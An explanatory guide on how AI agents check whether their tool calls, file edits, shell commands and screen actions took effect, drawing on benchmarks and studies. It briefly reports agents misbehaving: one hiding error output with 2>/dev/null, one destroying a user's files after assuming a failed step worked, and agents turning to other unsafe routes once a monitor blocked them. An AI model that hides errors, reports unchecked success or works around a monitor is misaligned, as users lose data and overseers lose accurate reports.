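# How AI agents check the effects of their actions by looking again

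## What it means to check an action's effect

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It uses a tool to take an action, such as editing a file or updating a record, reads the result, and chooses its next action. The harness is the software that runs the model's tool calls and returns the results. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate a screen, describes this loop. The developer sends a task, the model returns one or more actions such as clicks or keystrokes, and the harness runs them in order and sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the model returns no further actions. A trajectory is the full record of a run's actions and observations, in order.

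Checking an action's effect means looking at the environment again to see whether the action did what the agent intended. An agent that operates a screen automatically gets a new screenshot each turn, though one screenshot may have to cover a whole batch of actions. An agent that works through a programming interface usually gets only a short reply from the service and has to send a second request to learn more.

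Suppose a customer of an online shop has moved and wants her parcels sent to her new address. The agent finds a customer record and sends the new address to the shop's database. It receives "200 OK", the web's standard code for success, and then reads the record back.

### Request, acknowledgement, effect, observation

That exchange has four parts: the request the agent sent, the acknowledgement it received ("200 OK"), the effect, which is whatever changed in the database, and the observation, which is what the later read returns. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a tool call by an action a, a response r, and the state of the world before and after, S and S′. It calls a tool atomic when r faithfully encodes the step from S to S′. Much agent software treats every tool as atomic, but many real services are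 not. The later observation needs its own symbol, because a read can return something other than S′.

*2xx Successful* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the part of the HTTP standard on success codes, defines "200 OK" to mean that the request succeeded. Every code in the class means that the server received, understood and accepted the request. For a PUT, the type of request that replaces a stored record, *HTTP Semantics* (2022), by the same editors, limits the meaning of success to the time at which the server processed the request. Another client may change the record before the next read, or the server may process it further. The underlying reason, according to a draft of the standard from the IETF, the body that publishes it, is that the protocol can define only the messages that cross a server's interface, not what happens behind it. *End to end arguments in system design* (2022),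 a summary of an older paper on networks, makes a similar distinction at a lower level. A network can report that a packet reached the host, but only the application can report that it acted on the message.

Some tool replies are wrong. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) audited 34 state-changing tools in four agent benchmarks. MedAgentBench, one of the four, simulates an electronic health record. When an agent sends a write, the harness checks whether the request is well formed and returns a message that it was "accepted and executed successfully", but no code in the repository performs the write. The designers made this simplification deliberately and described it in their paper, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. In AgentDojo, another of the benchmarks, a car-rental tool leaves the booking's end time out of the stored record but includes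 it in the success message. A reply that repeats the agent's values is therefore weak evidence that they were stored, since the tool may have copied them from the request.

These are test environments, and the auditors already knew that some of them had defects. The cases therefore show that such replies exist, but they are weak evidence of how common the replies are in live services. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) does list the same fault, which it calls a "silent no-op", among the production failures it collects, and adds that the fault can lead an agent into an endless loop.

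The opposite mismatch, an effect without an acknowledgement, is at least as awkward. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) describes a request that the server commits, but whose reply is lost on the way back. The agent sees a timeout, just as it would if the server had committed nothing. Wang writes this as O(s_commit) = O(s_no-commit), meaning that both states produce the same observation. A better model could guess more accurately which state is likelier, but it could not reliably tell them apart from the timeout alone. The agent needs more evidence, or a next step that is safe in both states.

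### Postconditions and the three verdicts

A postcondition is a statement that must be true of the environment if the action had its intended effect. The term comes from the theory of programs, in which any input that satisfies a precondition P should lead to an output that satisfies a postcondition Q (summarised in *StateMirror*, 2026). A check is an observation the agent makes after an action to find out whether the postcondition holds. The simplest check is a read-back, in which the agent reads the changed file, record or screen again.

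The quality of the check depends on the statement behind it. "The customer record exists" was true before the agent did anything. Mansoor and colleagues give the example of an invoice, with the postcondition

C(S′) = [row exists] ∧ [row.invoice_id = a.invoice_id] ∧ [row.amount = a.amount].

A check on the first clause alone would accept a half-written row. For the address change, a reasonable first attempt is

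C(S′) = [address of c = new address] ∧ [address of d unchanged, for every other customer d],

where c is the customer who asked. The second part is what Bellibatlu and colleagues call a frame clause: everything outside the intended effect stays as it was. It is easy to forget, and an agent can seldom test it in full. Nor can software work out the postcondition from the request alone. It encodes knowledge of the domain, as Mansoor and colleagues point out, so somebody has to write it for each kind of task.

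A check can end in one of three verdicts: true if the evidence shows that the postcondition holds, false if the evidence shows that it does not, and unknown if the evidence cannot settle it. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) explains that the third verdict is unavoidable because an agent cannot directly tell whether a returned value is out of date, or whether an error reflects a passing fault. Unknown verdicts can also be common. When Bellibatlu and colleagues tested their written contracts on the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench, with full snapshots of the state before and after each call, 96 of 180 results were untestable because no probe reached the state in question.

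Treating unknown as false is the serious mistake, because a false verdict gives the agent grounds to repeat an action that may have already succeeded. Repeating an address update may do little damage, though it could overwrite a correction the customer has made in the meantime. A duplicate payment or email does damage immediately. Mansoor and colleagues tested this in a simulator where an agent had to activate a customer account and send exactly one welcome message while the tools timed out, returned old data or did half the work. At the highest fault level, an agent that retried directly left duplicate effects in 72% of 25 runs. An agent whose harness looked first, waited on unknown, and retried only on false left them in 20%. The test covered one small model on one simulated task, but the gap is wide.

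At least in its published algorithm, their wrapper runs the check only when the reply is ambiguous. It accepts a reply of success without checking, so it would accept MedAgentBench's empty success message.

An agent that doesn't know whether its action worked also shouldn't assume that it did. Otherwise, it would tell a customer that her address has changed when it has no evidence either way.

### The address change in four cases

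In each of the following cases the agent sent the new address and received "200 OK".

| What happened | What the read-back shows | Verdict the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Her record changed | New address | True |
| Another customer's record changed | Old address if the agent looks her up afresh; new address if it reuses the wrong identifier | False, once the agent has ruled out an old copy |
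| Her record changed, but the read came from an old copy | Old address | Unknown |
| Her record changed, and the shipping update that followed failed | New address | True for the record; unknown for the parcel until the agent looks there |

The agent can't tell these four situations apart from the address on the screen, which is either new or old. The new address may appear if the change succeeded, if the shipping update failed, or even if the agent changed the wrong customer's record. The old address may appear whether there was a serious error or none at all.

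The wrong-customer case is what *Look Before You Leap* (2026) calls a silent failure: the action takes effect, but the effect differs from the target. A clean failure, in which the service refuses the action or nothing changes, is easier to handle because the agent learns of it and can try again. In the silent case, perhaps two customers share a surname and the agent picked the wrong one. If it reads the record back under the same identifier, it finds the new address and the check passes. To catch the error, it has to find the record another way, for instance from the order number in the customer's message. If that check fails, sending the same update again would only write to the stranger's record a second time. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an unmet postcondition does not establish its own cause, since the agent may have picked the wrong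 target, followed a bad plan, or executed a good plan badly. In the shop, the agent has to restore the stranger's old address and enter the new one on the right customer's record.

Many services keep several copies of their data, so an agent that changes a record and then reads it may get a copy that hasn't been updated yet. A version number or last-updated time on the record may be enough to reveal this. Without one, the agent can wait and read again.

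In the last case, the read-back is accurate but the postcondition is too narrow. The customer cared about her parcels, and the shop's separate process for copying addresses into open shipments failed. Rereading the customer record won't reveal this failure, so the postcondition must also cover the shipments, and the agent must check them. Bellibatlu and colleagues found a similar partial effect in tau2-bench, where a tool cancels an airline reservation but never releases the seats.

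### Before or after, one step or the whole task

The wrong-customer error is also the one that a check before acting could have stopped. *StateMirror* adds such a check for coding agents, probing the workspace before a tool call runs to see whether the call's assumptions are true. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) scores agents on whether they had established evidence for the specific entity and its state before changing it, even when the outcome was correct. In the shop, the agent would need to confirm that the identifier belongs to the customer who wrote in.

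A strict check before an action refuses some valid actions. *Look Before You Leap* argues that this is worthwhile because an agent can recover from a refusal but often cannot recover from a silent failure. The argument depends on a faithful executor, meaning that the tool does what it should once the action goes through. A check beforehand cannot catch a tool that reports a write it never made, or a shipping process that fails a minute later, so the agent has to look again after acting to detect these failures.

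Checking one action also differs from checking the whole task before the agent stops. Every step can satisfy its own postcondition while the task remains undone, because the plan left something out or a later step reversed an earlier one. The task can also succeed despite a failed action if the agent finds another way. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found that the guarantees of runtime monitoring cover only single steps or short horizons. In one study they describe, a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents finished under 5% of their tasks both correctly and without breaking a safety rule, because they turned to other unsafe routes. That study concerned safety rules rather than effects, and nobody has yet replicated it, but it suggests that successful checks of individual steps are not enough to show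 that the task is finished.

Chen and colleagues count a check as the agent's own only if the agent gets the result while it can still act on it. A benchmark's grading program may find after the run that the address never changed, but by then the agent can't correct it for the customer. Of the 64 benchmarks Chen and colleagues examined, 3 explicitly measure how well agents check their own actions in this sense.

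### The questions in order

Somebody designing a check for a given action has five questions to answer, and each depends on the one before.

1. What should now be true? It helps to settle this before reading anything back, so that the result does not shape the standard. For the shop, the answer covers the right customer's record and her open shipments.

2. Where can the agent see it? Two views of the same system can disagree. In AgentDojo, cancelling a calendar event sets its status to cancelled, yet both tools that list events go on returning it, although the documentation promises that it will disappear. An agent that read only the status would get the wrong answer. Sometimes the evidence has to come from outside the record altogether: *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) mentions automatic callbacks and explicit approval by the user.

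3. When will it be visible? A read that comes too early can only return unknown, however carefully the designer wrote the postcondition.

4. What should the agent do if it is not there? On unknown, wait, look again or look elsewhere. On false, find out what went wrong before deciding whether to repeat the action, repair the damage or hand the matter to a person.

5. Is looking worth the cost? Every check spends tokens and time, and the return varies a good deal by model. In Wang's experiments, which deliberately fed agents false reports of success and failure, access to a check cut incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points overall. The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already cautious enough in its reports to avoid the errors. The kind of failure matters as well. Across 1,920 trials with six models, *Loud Failures,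 Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents treated a failure as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool reported an error, and 58.8% when it returned a well-formed wrong value. (They also reported problems that did not exist in 26.8% of cases.) So a check has most to add where the reply looks fine. Getting agents to make good use of one is harder than it sounds, since a prompt that asked for a check after every call did not close the gap.

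## Checking file edits, shell commands and code changes

A coding agent can check its work more easily than the agent in the shop. Its files are usually on the machine where its commands run, so a read returns the latest write and the agent seldom has to wait. Most errors happen because the agent looks at the wrong thing, such as the exit status of the wrong command, correct permissions on the wrong directory, or a test run that contained no tests.

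### File edits

Many coding agents edit a file by sending a diff, which lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. In OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, a guide to one such tool, the model proposes the diff, and the developer's code applies it and returns "completed" or "failed", so the status is only as reliable as that code. In the guide's sample implementation, a successful edit returns "Updated" and the file's path, but not where in the file the new lines went.

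To check an edit, the agent should:

1. Run `git diff` on the file, or re-read the changed lines with some of the code around them. (Git is the program most projects use to record versions of their code.)
2. Run a parser or a linter, a program that reads code without running it and reports errors such as undefined names.
3. Run `git status` to see whether any other file changed.

A diff, a full re-read and a checksum (a short code computed from all the bytes of a file) answer different questions.

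| Check | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Diff against the last commit | Every line added or removed, including deletions and changes the agent did not intend | New files that Git does not track yet; code elsewhere that relied on the old lines |
| Full re-read | The finished file, with the new lines in their surroundings | What the file held before, so a lost function is easy to overlook; every other file |
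| Checksum | Whether any byte changed, including line endings and encoding | Where the change is, and whether it is right, unless the agent already has the checksum of the correct file |

A diff is usually the best default, since it is short and shows deletions. But if the file already had uncommitted changes, the diff mixes them with the agent's. Re-reading the file helps more when the edit moves or nests code and the indentation matters. Checksums suit copies and downloads, where the agent knows exactly what the file should contain. They also reveal changes by somebody else. The harness that Fan, Zhang and colleagues built in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a checksum to detect that a file has changed outside the agent's own edits.

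The same harness automatically lints every Python file that the agent edits with the harness's file tools, and adds the findings to the tool's reply. If the agent rewrites a file with a shell command instead, it has to run the linter and `git diff` itself. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes another coding assistant, whose prompt forbids such shell edits because they bypass its harness's record of which files the agent has read.

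Linting also has an awkward blind spot. *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a user's report on Google's developer forum, describes a bulk rewrite by Google's coding tool that left many files blank. An empty Python file is valid Python, so a parser would accept it. A diff would list every line as deleted. The user asked for the tool to stop whenever many files suddenly shrink, which is a sensible postcondition for any bulk edit. (This is one person's account, and the report leaves out the source code.)

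### Shell commands

When a shell command ends, it returns a number called an exit code, and by convention 0 means success. Harnesses often rely on this code. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that labels a command "COMPLETED" if the code is 0 and "FAILED" otherwise. But an exit code of 0 is weak evidence that the command had its intended effect.

A pipeline, in which the output of one command feeds the next, can hide a failure. Agents often write commands such as `pytest tests | tail -5`, which runs a project's tests and keeps the last five lines of output. By default, a pipeline returns the exit code of its last command, according to *Pipelines* in GNU's manual for the Bash shell. Here that command is `tail`, which succeeds whether or not the tests pass. With `set -o pipefail`, the pipeline returns a failure if any command in it fails. This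 setting can cause false alarms with `head`, which stops reading early and may make the command before it exit with an error.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, worked on projects whose instruction files named folders that had since moved. One of the outdated lines was a test command. In 64 of the 80 runs with that line, at least one call ran no tests, and the harness flagged none of those calls as errors because the agents had piped the output through `tail` or `head`. In 16 of the 38 runs in which Haiku used the old path, it also hid the error message by adding `2>/dev/null`, which discards error output.

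A command can also return 0 because it found nothing to do. `sed -i 's/old/new/' FILE` replaces text in a file, and exits with 0 even if "old" never occurs there. A command started in the background returns 0 at once, even if it fails later. A nonzero code doesn't always mean failure, either. `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match, which may be the result the agent wanted.

The most harmful case is a command that succeeds on the wrong target. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, annotated 1,184 failed runs of terminal agents. In one run, the agent had to build a website inside a repository. It searched for the repository's folder, passed the result to `cd` (the command that changes directory) and got no output. The search probably found nothing, so the command became `cd .`, which succeeds and leaves the agent where it was. The agent took the lack of output as a sign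 of success and built every page in the wrong directory. It made the mistake at step 2, but the first error appeared at step 23, when Git reported that there was no repository. Running `pwd`, which prints the current directory, would have revealed the mistake immediately.

Another agent in their collection had to set permissions on `/srv/shared`. It wrongly concluded that it lacked the rights to create that directory and made one under its home directory instead. It then ran `getfacl`, which lists permissions, on the new directory rather than the one in the task, so the permissions looked correct. An agent should therefore copy the target of a check from the task rather than from its last command.

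Acting on an unverified assumption was the most common cause of failure in the study, at 30.7% of failed runs. Half of the runs had made their decisive mistake by step 7, but visible signs typically appeared around step 16. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The delay is still a good reason to check early, when a check takes one short command and little work depends on the result.

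An unchecked failure can permanently destroy data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records a product manager's report that Google's Gemini CLI, a terminal agent, failed to create a directory in July 2025 and carried on as if it existed. It then tried to move his files there one by one, overwriting all but one. If a destination folder doesn't exist, a move command can treat its name as a new file name, so each file replaces the one before it. Listing the folder before the first move would have prevented the loss, whereas checking after the last move could only have revealed it.

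What the agent should query depends on the command.

| Command | How it can return 0 without the intended effect | State to query |
|---|---|---|
| `cd DIR` | `DIR` resolves to the current or another directory | `pwd`, and `git rev-parse --show-toplevel` for the repository |
| `mv FILE DIR` | `DIR` does not exist, so the file takes its name | A listing of both places, with the number of files |
| `sed -i` | The pattern matches nothing, or too much | `git diff FILE` |
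| `rm -f FILE` | The name was misspelt and no such file existed | A listing of the full path given in the task |
| `pip install PACKAGE` | It installs into a different copy of Python | The package's version and location, from the Python that runs the program |
| Starting a server in the background | The server crashes a moment later | The running process, its start time and its reply to a request |

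*Caruca* (2025) automatically works out what a command requires and what it changes by tracing its system calls and comparing the file system before and after it runs. An agent can do a crude version of this by listing a directory before and after running an unfamiliar command.

### Checks that run before the command or edit

*Look Before You Leap* instead tries to stop a bad command or edit before it runs. For commands, the study altered 1,986 valid examples from a public collection to produce 7,944 invalid ones, divided equally between programs that don't exist, broken syntax, invalid long options and invalid short options. Together the 9,930 commands covered 482 tools. The checker tested whether the shell could parse each command, whether the program was installed, and whether its help pages listed the options.

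The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. The tests for syntax and missing programs caught half of the errors with no false alarms. Every false alarm came from options that the tool accepted but the checker had failed to extract from the help text. When the checker stopped checking one ambiguous kind of option (a single dash followed by several letters), false alarms fell to 7.0%. Detection stayed the same, but only because none of the invalid commands in the test used this kind of option.

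These figures measure how well the checker finds invalid commands, not how well it finds silent failures. Half of the invalid commands called a missing program or had broken syntax, errors the shell would have reported anyway.

The results for edits are more relevant to silent failures. The study prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files and determined the correct result of each in advance. It expressed each edit in several formats and shifted or re-indented the file before applying the edit, as might happen between an agent's read and its edit. Edits that had to match quoted code exactly never changed the wrong lines, because they failed when the code did not match. Edits that gave line numbers silently corrupted 99.1% of files after a shift of one line. Edits that named a function changed the wrong function 12.7% of the time even without a shift, because two functions had the same name. Approximate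 matching of quoted code was wrong in 2.3% of single edits but 39% of edits that changed several places at once.

The study's own tool, Robust-Apply, first looks for a unique match, ignoring differences in spacing if necessary. Failing that, it compares the two best approximate matches, with similarity scores s₁ and s₂, and applies the edit only if

s₁ ≥ 0.90 and s₁ − s₂ ≥ 0.20.

Robust-Apply refuses an edit unless the best match is close and clearly better than the runner-up. In 8,320 trials, it silently misapplied one edit (0.01%), when the standard `patch` program put a change at a shifted location. This strictness also makes it refuse often. On single edits to files that had changed, it succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 98% for approximate matching. After a refusal, the agent can re-read the file and try again.

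How often real agents make these mistakes is still unknown. The study used artificial errors, and the 42 commands and 9 edits in its sample of real model output were all valid.

Tests run after an action can miss silent failures, because a test passes if it doesn't cover the damaged lines. *Look Before You Leap* makes this argument about checks after an action in general, but it doesn't apply to diffs, which show the overwritten lines whatever the tests cover. A check before the action cannot show whether a deletion removed the right file, an edit was saved, a formatter left the new lines alone, or the program now works.

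### Code changes

An agent can make exactly the edit it intended and still not fix the bug. The usual procedure is to reproduce the failure, rerun the same test after the fix, and then run the project's existing tests (the regression suite) to see whether the fix broke anything else. The prompt in *KISS Sorcar* includes explicit instructions for the first two steps.

Reproducing the failure matters because a test that passes after a fix is evidence for the fix only if it failed before. Agents often skip this step. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop a feature over several stages, found that agents had first run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of the 321 stages checked for this (7.2%). A test that the agent wrote itself may also repeat the misunderstanding behind the fix.

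Even a good test can mislead if it doesn't run on the new code, or doesn't run at all.

The test runner pytest returns 0 if all tests passed, 1 if some failed, 4 if the command was wrong and 5 if it found no tests, according to pytest's *Exit codes*. An agent that pipes the output loses this distinction, so it should also read the number of tests in the summary, because a run with no tests also has 0 failures.

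In a compiled language, the tests may run a stale build, made before the agent's last edit. The agent should rebuild and confirm that the program is newer than every source file. In Python, the tests may import an installed copy of a package instead of the files the agent is editing. Printing the module's `__file__` attribute shows which copy Python loaded.

Many servers load their code only when they start, so they keep running the old code after an edit. If the agent starts a new server while the old one still occupies the port (the numbered address where it receives requests), the new one may exit with an error while the old one keeps answering requests. If the agent launched the new server in the background, the launch command still returns 0, the code for success. The agent should stop the old process and confirm that the one now answering started after the edit. Better still, the server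 can report which version of the code it is running.

Stale code can produce a false failure as easily as a false pass. If the fix is right but the test runs the old code, the test fails again and the agent may start changing lines that were already correct. Zhao and colleagues found that repairing the wrong problem, whatever the cause, was the main activity in 24% of failed runs after they could no longer be recovered, and took up 39% of the wasted steps. When a test still fails after a plausible fix, it is worth checking which code ran before making more edits.

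### One bug fix from start to finish

One project Mehtiyev and colleagues used was pyflow, which analyses Python programs. They planted a bug in it by negating a condition, which made one test fail. The project's instruction file listed `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for agents to run, but those tests had moved to `tests/analysis/ifds`. The sequence below is a more careful version of the runs they published. `FILE` stands for the faulty source file and `TEST` for the failing test.

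1. `git status --short` prints nothing. The agent is starting from a clean copy, so any later difference is its own work.

2. `pytest tests/ifds` reports that the folder doesn't exist and returns 4. No test has run, so the agent has learned nothing about the bug. (With `| tail` on the end, the same command would have returned 0.)

3. `git ls-files "*ifds*"` lists every tracked file with "ifds" in its path, which reveals the new test folder.

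4. `pytest tests/analysis/ifds` reports one failure and returns 1. The agent has reproduced a failure, and should compare the message with the bug report. A missing module would also make a test fail, but it would be a different problem.

5. `pytest --continue-on-collection-errors` runs the whole suite before the edit and gives a baseline of p tests passed, one failed and two errors. The errors also appeared in the published runs, and came from a test folder that needs a module missing from the environment. Errors like these can stop pytest before it runs any test, so the option tells it to continue with the rest.

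6. The agent removes the negation. `git diff` shows one changed condition in one file, so the edit went where it should and nowhere else. `ruff check FILE`, which runs a linter, finds no errors. That rules out a typing mistake but says nothing about the bug, since the faulty version was valid code too.

7. `pytest TEST` reports one test passed and returns 0. The same test failed in step 4, and the diff contains the only change since then, so the fix almost certainly explains the result. (A test that fails at random would be the exception.) The change of result also shows that pytest loaded the edited file and not an old copy.

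8. `pytest --continue-on-collection-errors` now reports p + 1 tests passed, none failed and the same two errors. The fix broke nothing that the suite could test in this environment. The exit code is still not 0, because of the two errors, so an agent that looked only at the code would wrongly conclude that the fix had failed. If the total number of tests had fallen, the agent would need to find out which ones had disappeared.

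9. `git status --short` lists one modified file. If the agent edits anything after this, even a comment, steps 7 and 8 no longer describe the final code and it should run them again.

In the published example, Sonnet needed three test calls to confirm its fix with the outdated instruction and one with the corrected version. Across all the pyflow tasks, it used 7.8 tool calls per run with the outdated instruction and 5.8 with the corrected one, a difference that Mehtiyev and colleagues call exploratory. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated instruction, its first check of the fix ran no tests. It still fixed the bug in all 40 runs and went on to run tests outside the missing folder in each. The printed output showed that no tests had run, so an agent that read it could recover. Software that checked only the exit code would have recorded an untested fix as tested. No agent corrected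 an instruction file in any of the experiment's 732 runs, so the next agent to open the project would start with the same broken command.

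## Checking clicks and typing on a screen

A coding agent can read back the file it has just changed, but an agent that clicks and types in a web page or desktop program works mostly from screenshots. A screenshot can be taken before the effect of an action appears. It also shows only what the program is displaying, which may differ from what the program has saved.

### The screenshot loop

An agent that operates a screen acts, waits for the interface to respond, gets a screenshot, and decides what to do next. The harness, which the model companies' guides call the application, takes the screenshots, but the companies differ on who decides when to take one.

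OpenAI offers two ways for a model to operate a screen. With its computer tool, the application captures the screen after each list of actions the model returns. Each list arrives with the status "completed" before any action has been carried out, because the status means only that the model has finished writing the list. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now recommends the second way, where the model writes a short script and the application runs it. The model then gets a picture only if its script takes one, so an agent can act several times without seeing the result. In its sample instructions, OpenAI tells the model to check the screen after a short group of actions.

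Google has the application take a new screenshot after the action finishes. In an earlier version of its guide, Google also has the application send the page's current web address. This helps when two pages look alike, because a new address shows that the click opened a different page.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, leaves more of the choice to the model. Taking a screenshot is one of 17 actions Claude can request, and Claude usually requests it at the end of a group of actions. If it doesn't, the application can attach a screenshot.

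| Interface | Who decides when to capture the screen | What the model gets back after a click |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, computer tool | The application, after each list of actions | A screenshot |
| OpenAI, code execution | The model, in its script | Whatever the script outputs |
| Google | The application, after the action | A screenshot |
| Anthropic | Claude, though the application can add a screenshot | A short text such as "OK", and a picture if Claude asked for one |

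The "OK" reply means only that the application sent the click. It would send the same reply if the click had landed on an empty part of the page. Anthropic tells developers to stop a group of actions at the first failure, but a misplaced click raises no error, so the typing that follows still goes ahead.

A fresh picture also helps only if the model uses it. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests a prompt that tells it to take a screenshot after each step, evaluate the outcome, and move on only once it has confirmed the step. Other models notice a failure but respond badly. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, measured how quickly agents complete tasks on a computer. At its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash Preview kept repeating actions that had failed, such as entering spreadsheet text through key combinations.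 It took 492 seconds per task and scored 33.6%. At the medium setting it took 268 seconds and scored 57.6%. (The best models in the study scored above 90% on the same tasks.)

### What a screenshot can miss

A screenshot taken too early shows the old page. In one run that Aggarwal and colleagues published, GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" dialog, but the screenshot didn't show it. The agent did nothing else before requesting another screenshot 5.8 seconds later, which showed the dialog. Looking again was the right response. If the agent had been submitting an order and had taken the first screenshot as proof of failure, it might have clicked again and placed a second order.

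A page can also show a change before the server has accepted it. Many web applications display the new value immediately and send it to the server in the background, which developers call an optimistic update. If the server rejects the change, the page may switch back a moment later or show a small error. A screenshot taken before that happens shows a change the server never made. Reloading the page gives better evidence because the browser has to fetch the data again.

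Confirmation messages have the opposite problem, since many disappear after a few seconds. In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra at its low setting took 89.5 seconds per task and sent 5.9 groups of actions, or about one every 15 seconds. A message that appeared just after one screenshot could easily have gone before the next, so if the agent never saw the message, the verdict is unknown rather than false.

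A screenshot may not clearly show what an action did. On a long form, the error may appear at the top while the agent is looking at the "Save" button at the bottom. A narrow field may show only the end of a long value. The application may also have to shrink a screenshot to fit the model's image limits, which can make small text unreadable. Anthropic provides a zoom action that captures one region again at full resolution. In a sample prompt for phones, Google tells the model to scroll or click into any cut-off text before answering.

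Typing errors are harder to see. The text goes to whichever field has the keyboard focus, so if the previous click missed, a new postcode may end up in the street field. Even when the right field has focus, the text can change before it arrives. Aggarwal and colleagues built a small desktop application that records the input it receives, and sent it 94 kinds of clicks, key presses and text through a common set of tools. Eleven arrived wrong. For example, typing "<" produced ">", accented characters disappeared, and the name of a shell variable turned into a file path. The software around the models also had faults. In one harness for Gemini, a request to scroll down scrolled up, and a request to press F5 typed the characters "F5".

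The researchers fixed these faults, and all 94 cases then passed five times each. Other tools will have different faults, so 11 in 94 is weak evidence of how common such faults are. A model that sends the right text and gets "OK" back can't tell from that reply whether the text was entered correctly. It has to compare what is in the field with the text it sent, character by character if the value is a name, an account number or an address.

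Finally, a filled-in form can look exactly the same before and after it is saved, so every field may be correct on the screen when the server has none of the data. Google's sample prompt includes an instruction to save any changes the model makes.

### Pixels, element trees and stored data

A browser holds each page as a tree of elements and derives from it an accessibility tree, which describes the page's text, buttons and fields for screen readers. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives Claude the accessibility tree as text. A search box appears as `textbox "Search docs"` with a reference such as `ref_3`, and Claude can use the reference instead of a screen position to click on the box.

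| Where the agent looks | What it shows best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Layout, images, and whether something covers a button | Anything off screen, small differences in text, what the server has stored |
| Element or accessibility tree | Exact text, and elements off screen | Drawings, video, visual faults, what the server has stored |
| Separate query of the application's data | What the application has stored | Whether the page displays it properly |

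For text and form fields, the tree is usually the better first choice because it often uses fewer tokens than a screenshot and the agent doesn't have to read characters from an image. But the agent must request the right part of the tree. Anthropic's tool returns only visible elements unless Claude requests all of them. The tree often lacks useful entries for interfaces that a program draws itself, remote desktops, frames from other websites, and long lists that load as the user scrolls. For these, the agent needs a screenshot.

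References go out of date when the page changes. Anthropic tells developers to return an error for an outdated reference, and not to renumber references while Claude may still have the old ones. If an application renumbered them, `ref_3` might point to a different button, and a click would succeed on the wrong button.

Desktop programs can have accessibility trees too. gptme's *How to Automate GUIs with Computer Use*, a guide to an agent that runs on the user's computer, recommends using these trees rather than screen positions, because a button called "Save" keeps its name when the window moves. Screen positions are the fallback for games and other programs that don't provide a tree.

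Screenshots and trees are limited to the page in front of the user, and so is a second agent that judges the run from the final screen. Anthropic's browser tool has an optional action that lists the page's network requests with their status codes. This list is better evidence that a form reached the server, but a success code only means that the server acknowledged the request. To find out what the application stored, the agent has to query its data separately.

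Cua's *Verify a desktop action*, a guide from a developer of desktop-control software, contains a small working example. A local web page has one text field, and a separate address, `/state`, returns what the page has received. The program then works as follows:

1. It captures the desktop.
2. It generates a random value, such as `cua-2ca7d7cc81`, types it into the field and submits it.
3. It reads `/state` repeatedly until that exact value appears.
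4. Only then does it capture the desktop again.

The random value can't be left over from an earlier run, so finding it at `/state` is strong evidence that this action worked. The exact match would also catch a dropped character or text that went into another window. The program waits for the value before taking the second picture, so a slow page can't look like a failed action.

The example also handles a lost reply, where the program times out but its typing may have reached the operating system. Cua's program then reads `/state`, accepts the action if the value is there, and otherwise stops with an error. As a precaution, it doesn't type again, because the first text might still arrive later and the same thing would be entered twice.

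Cua built this page for the test, and most websites have no `/state`. If the service has a programming interface, the agent can read the record through that. If not, it can open the record in a new tab. This check is less independent because the same website displays both pages, but the new tab doesn't contain the text the agent typed into the form. The agent should also read the record before it changes anything, because if the new address was already there, finding it afterwards wouldn't show that the agent's change was saved.

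### How long to wait

The simplest approach is to sleep for a fixed time after every action. Anthropic's guide gives half a second as an example. Google's sample code waits up to five seconds for the page to load and then sleeps for one more. Any fixed time is too long for some actions and too short for others. According to gptme, capturing a screenshot usually takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, but opening a new terminal window can take one to four seconds on a fresh virtual display, so a screenshot taken after a two-second sleep would sometimes not show the window.

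If a page takes longer than five seconds to load, Google's code also returns a timeout error as the result of the click, even though the click may have worked. An agent that believed the error might click again, so it should first check the screenshot returned with the error.

A second approach is to wait until the screen settles. gptme has a command that performs an action and returns a screenshot once the picture stops changing, with a default limit of three seconds. This adapts to fast and slow programs. But a page that hasn't started to respond also looks settled, and an animation may never settle. gptme's other command, which waits for the screen to change, avoids the first problem, but an unrelated notification could trigger it.

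The third approach is to wait for something specific, such as the heading of the next page or a message that says "Address saved". Cua's program waits for a specific value. An agent that writes its own browser scripts can use Playwright, the browser library in OpenAI's and Google's examples. The agent should first check that the element isn't already on the page, perhaps from an earlier save. It should also watch for likely error messages, so that it doesn't wait out the whole time limit when a form is refused. This is the best of the three approaches when the agent knows what success should look like, and waiting for the page to settle is a reasonable fallback when it doesn't.

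Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much time fixed waits add by timing single actions in OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks, and in Gym-Anything, software that runs test environments for agents. The table gives the average delay between sending a click and receiving the screenshot.

| Part of the delay | OSWorld | Gym-Anything |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed waits | 2,000 ms | 2,100 ms |
| Performing the click | 199 ms | 154 ms |
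| Capturing and sending the screenshot | 325 ms | 497 ms |
| Other | under 1 ms | 53 ms |
| Total | 2,524 ms | 2,804 ms |

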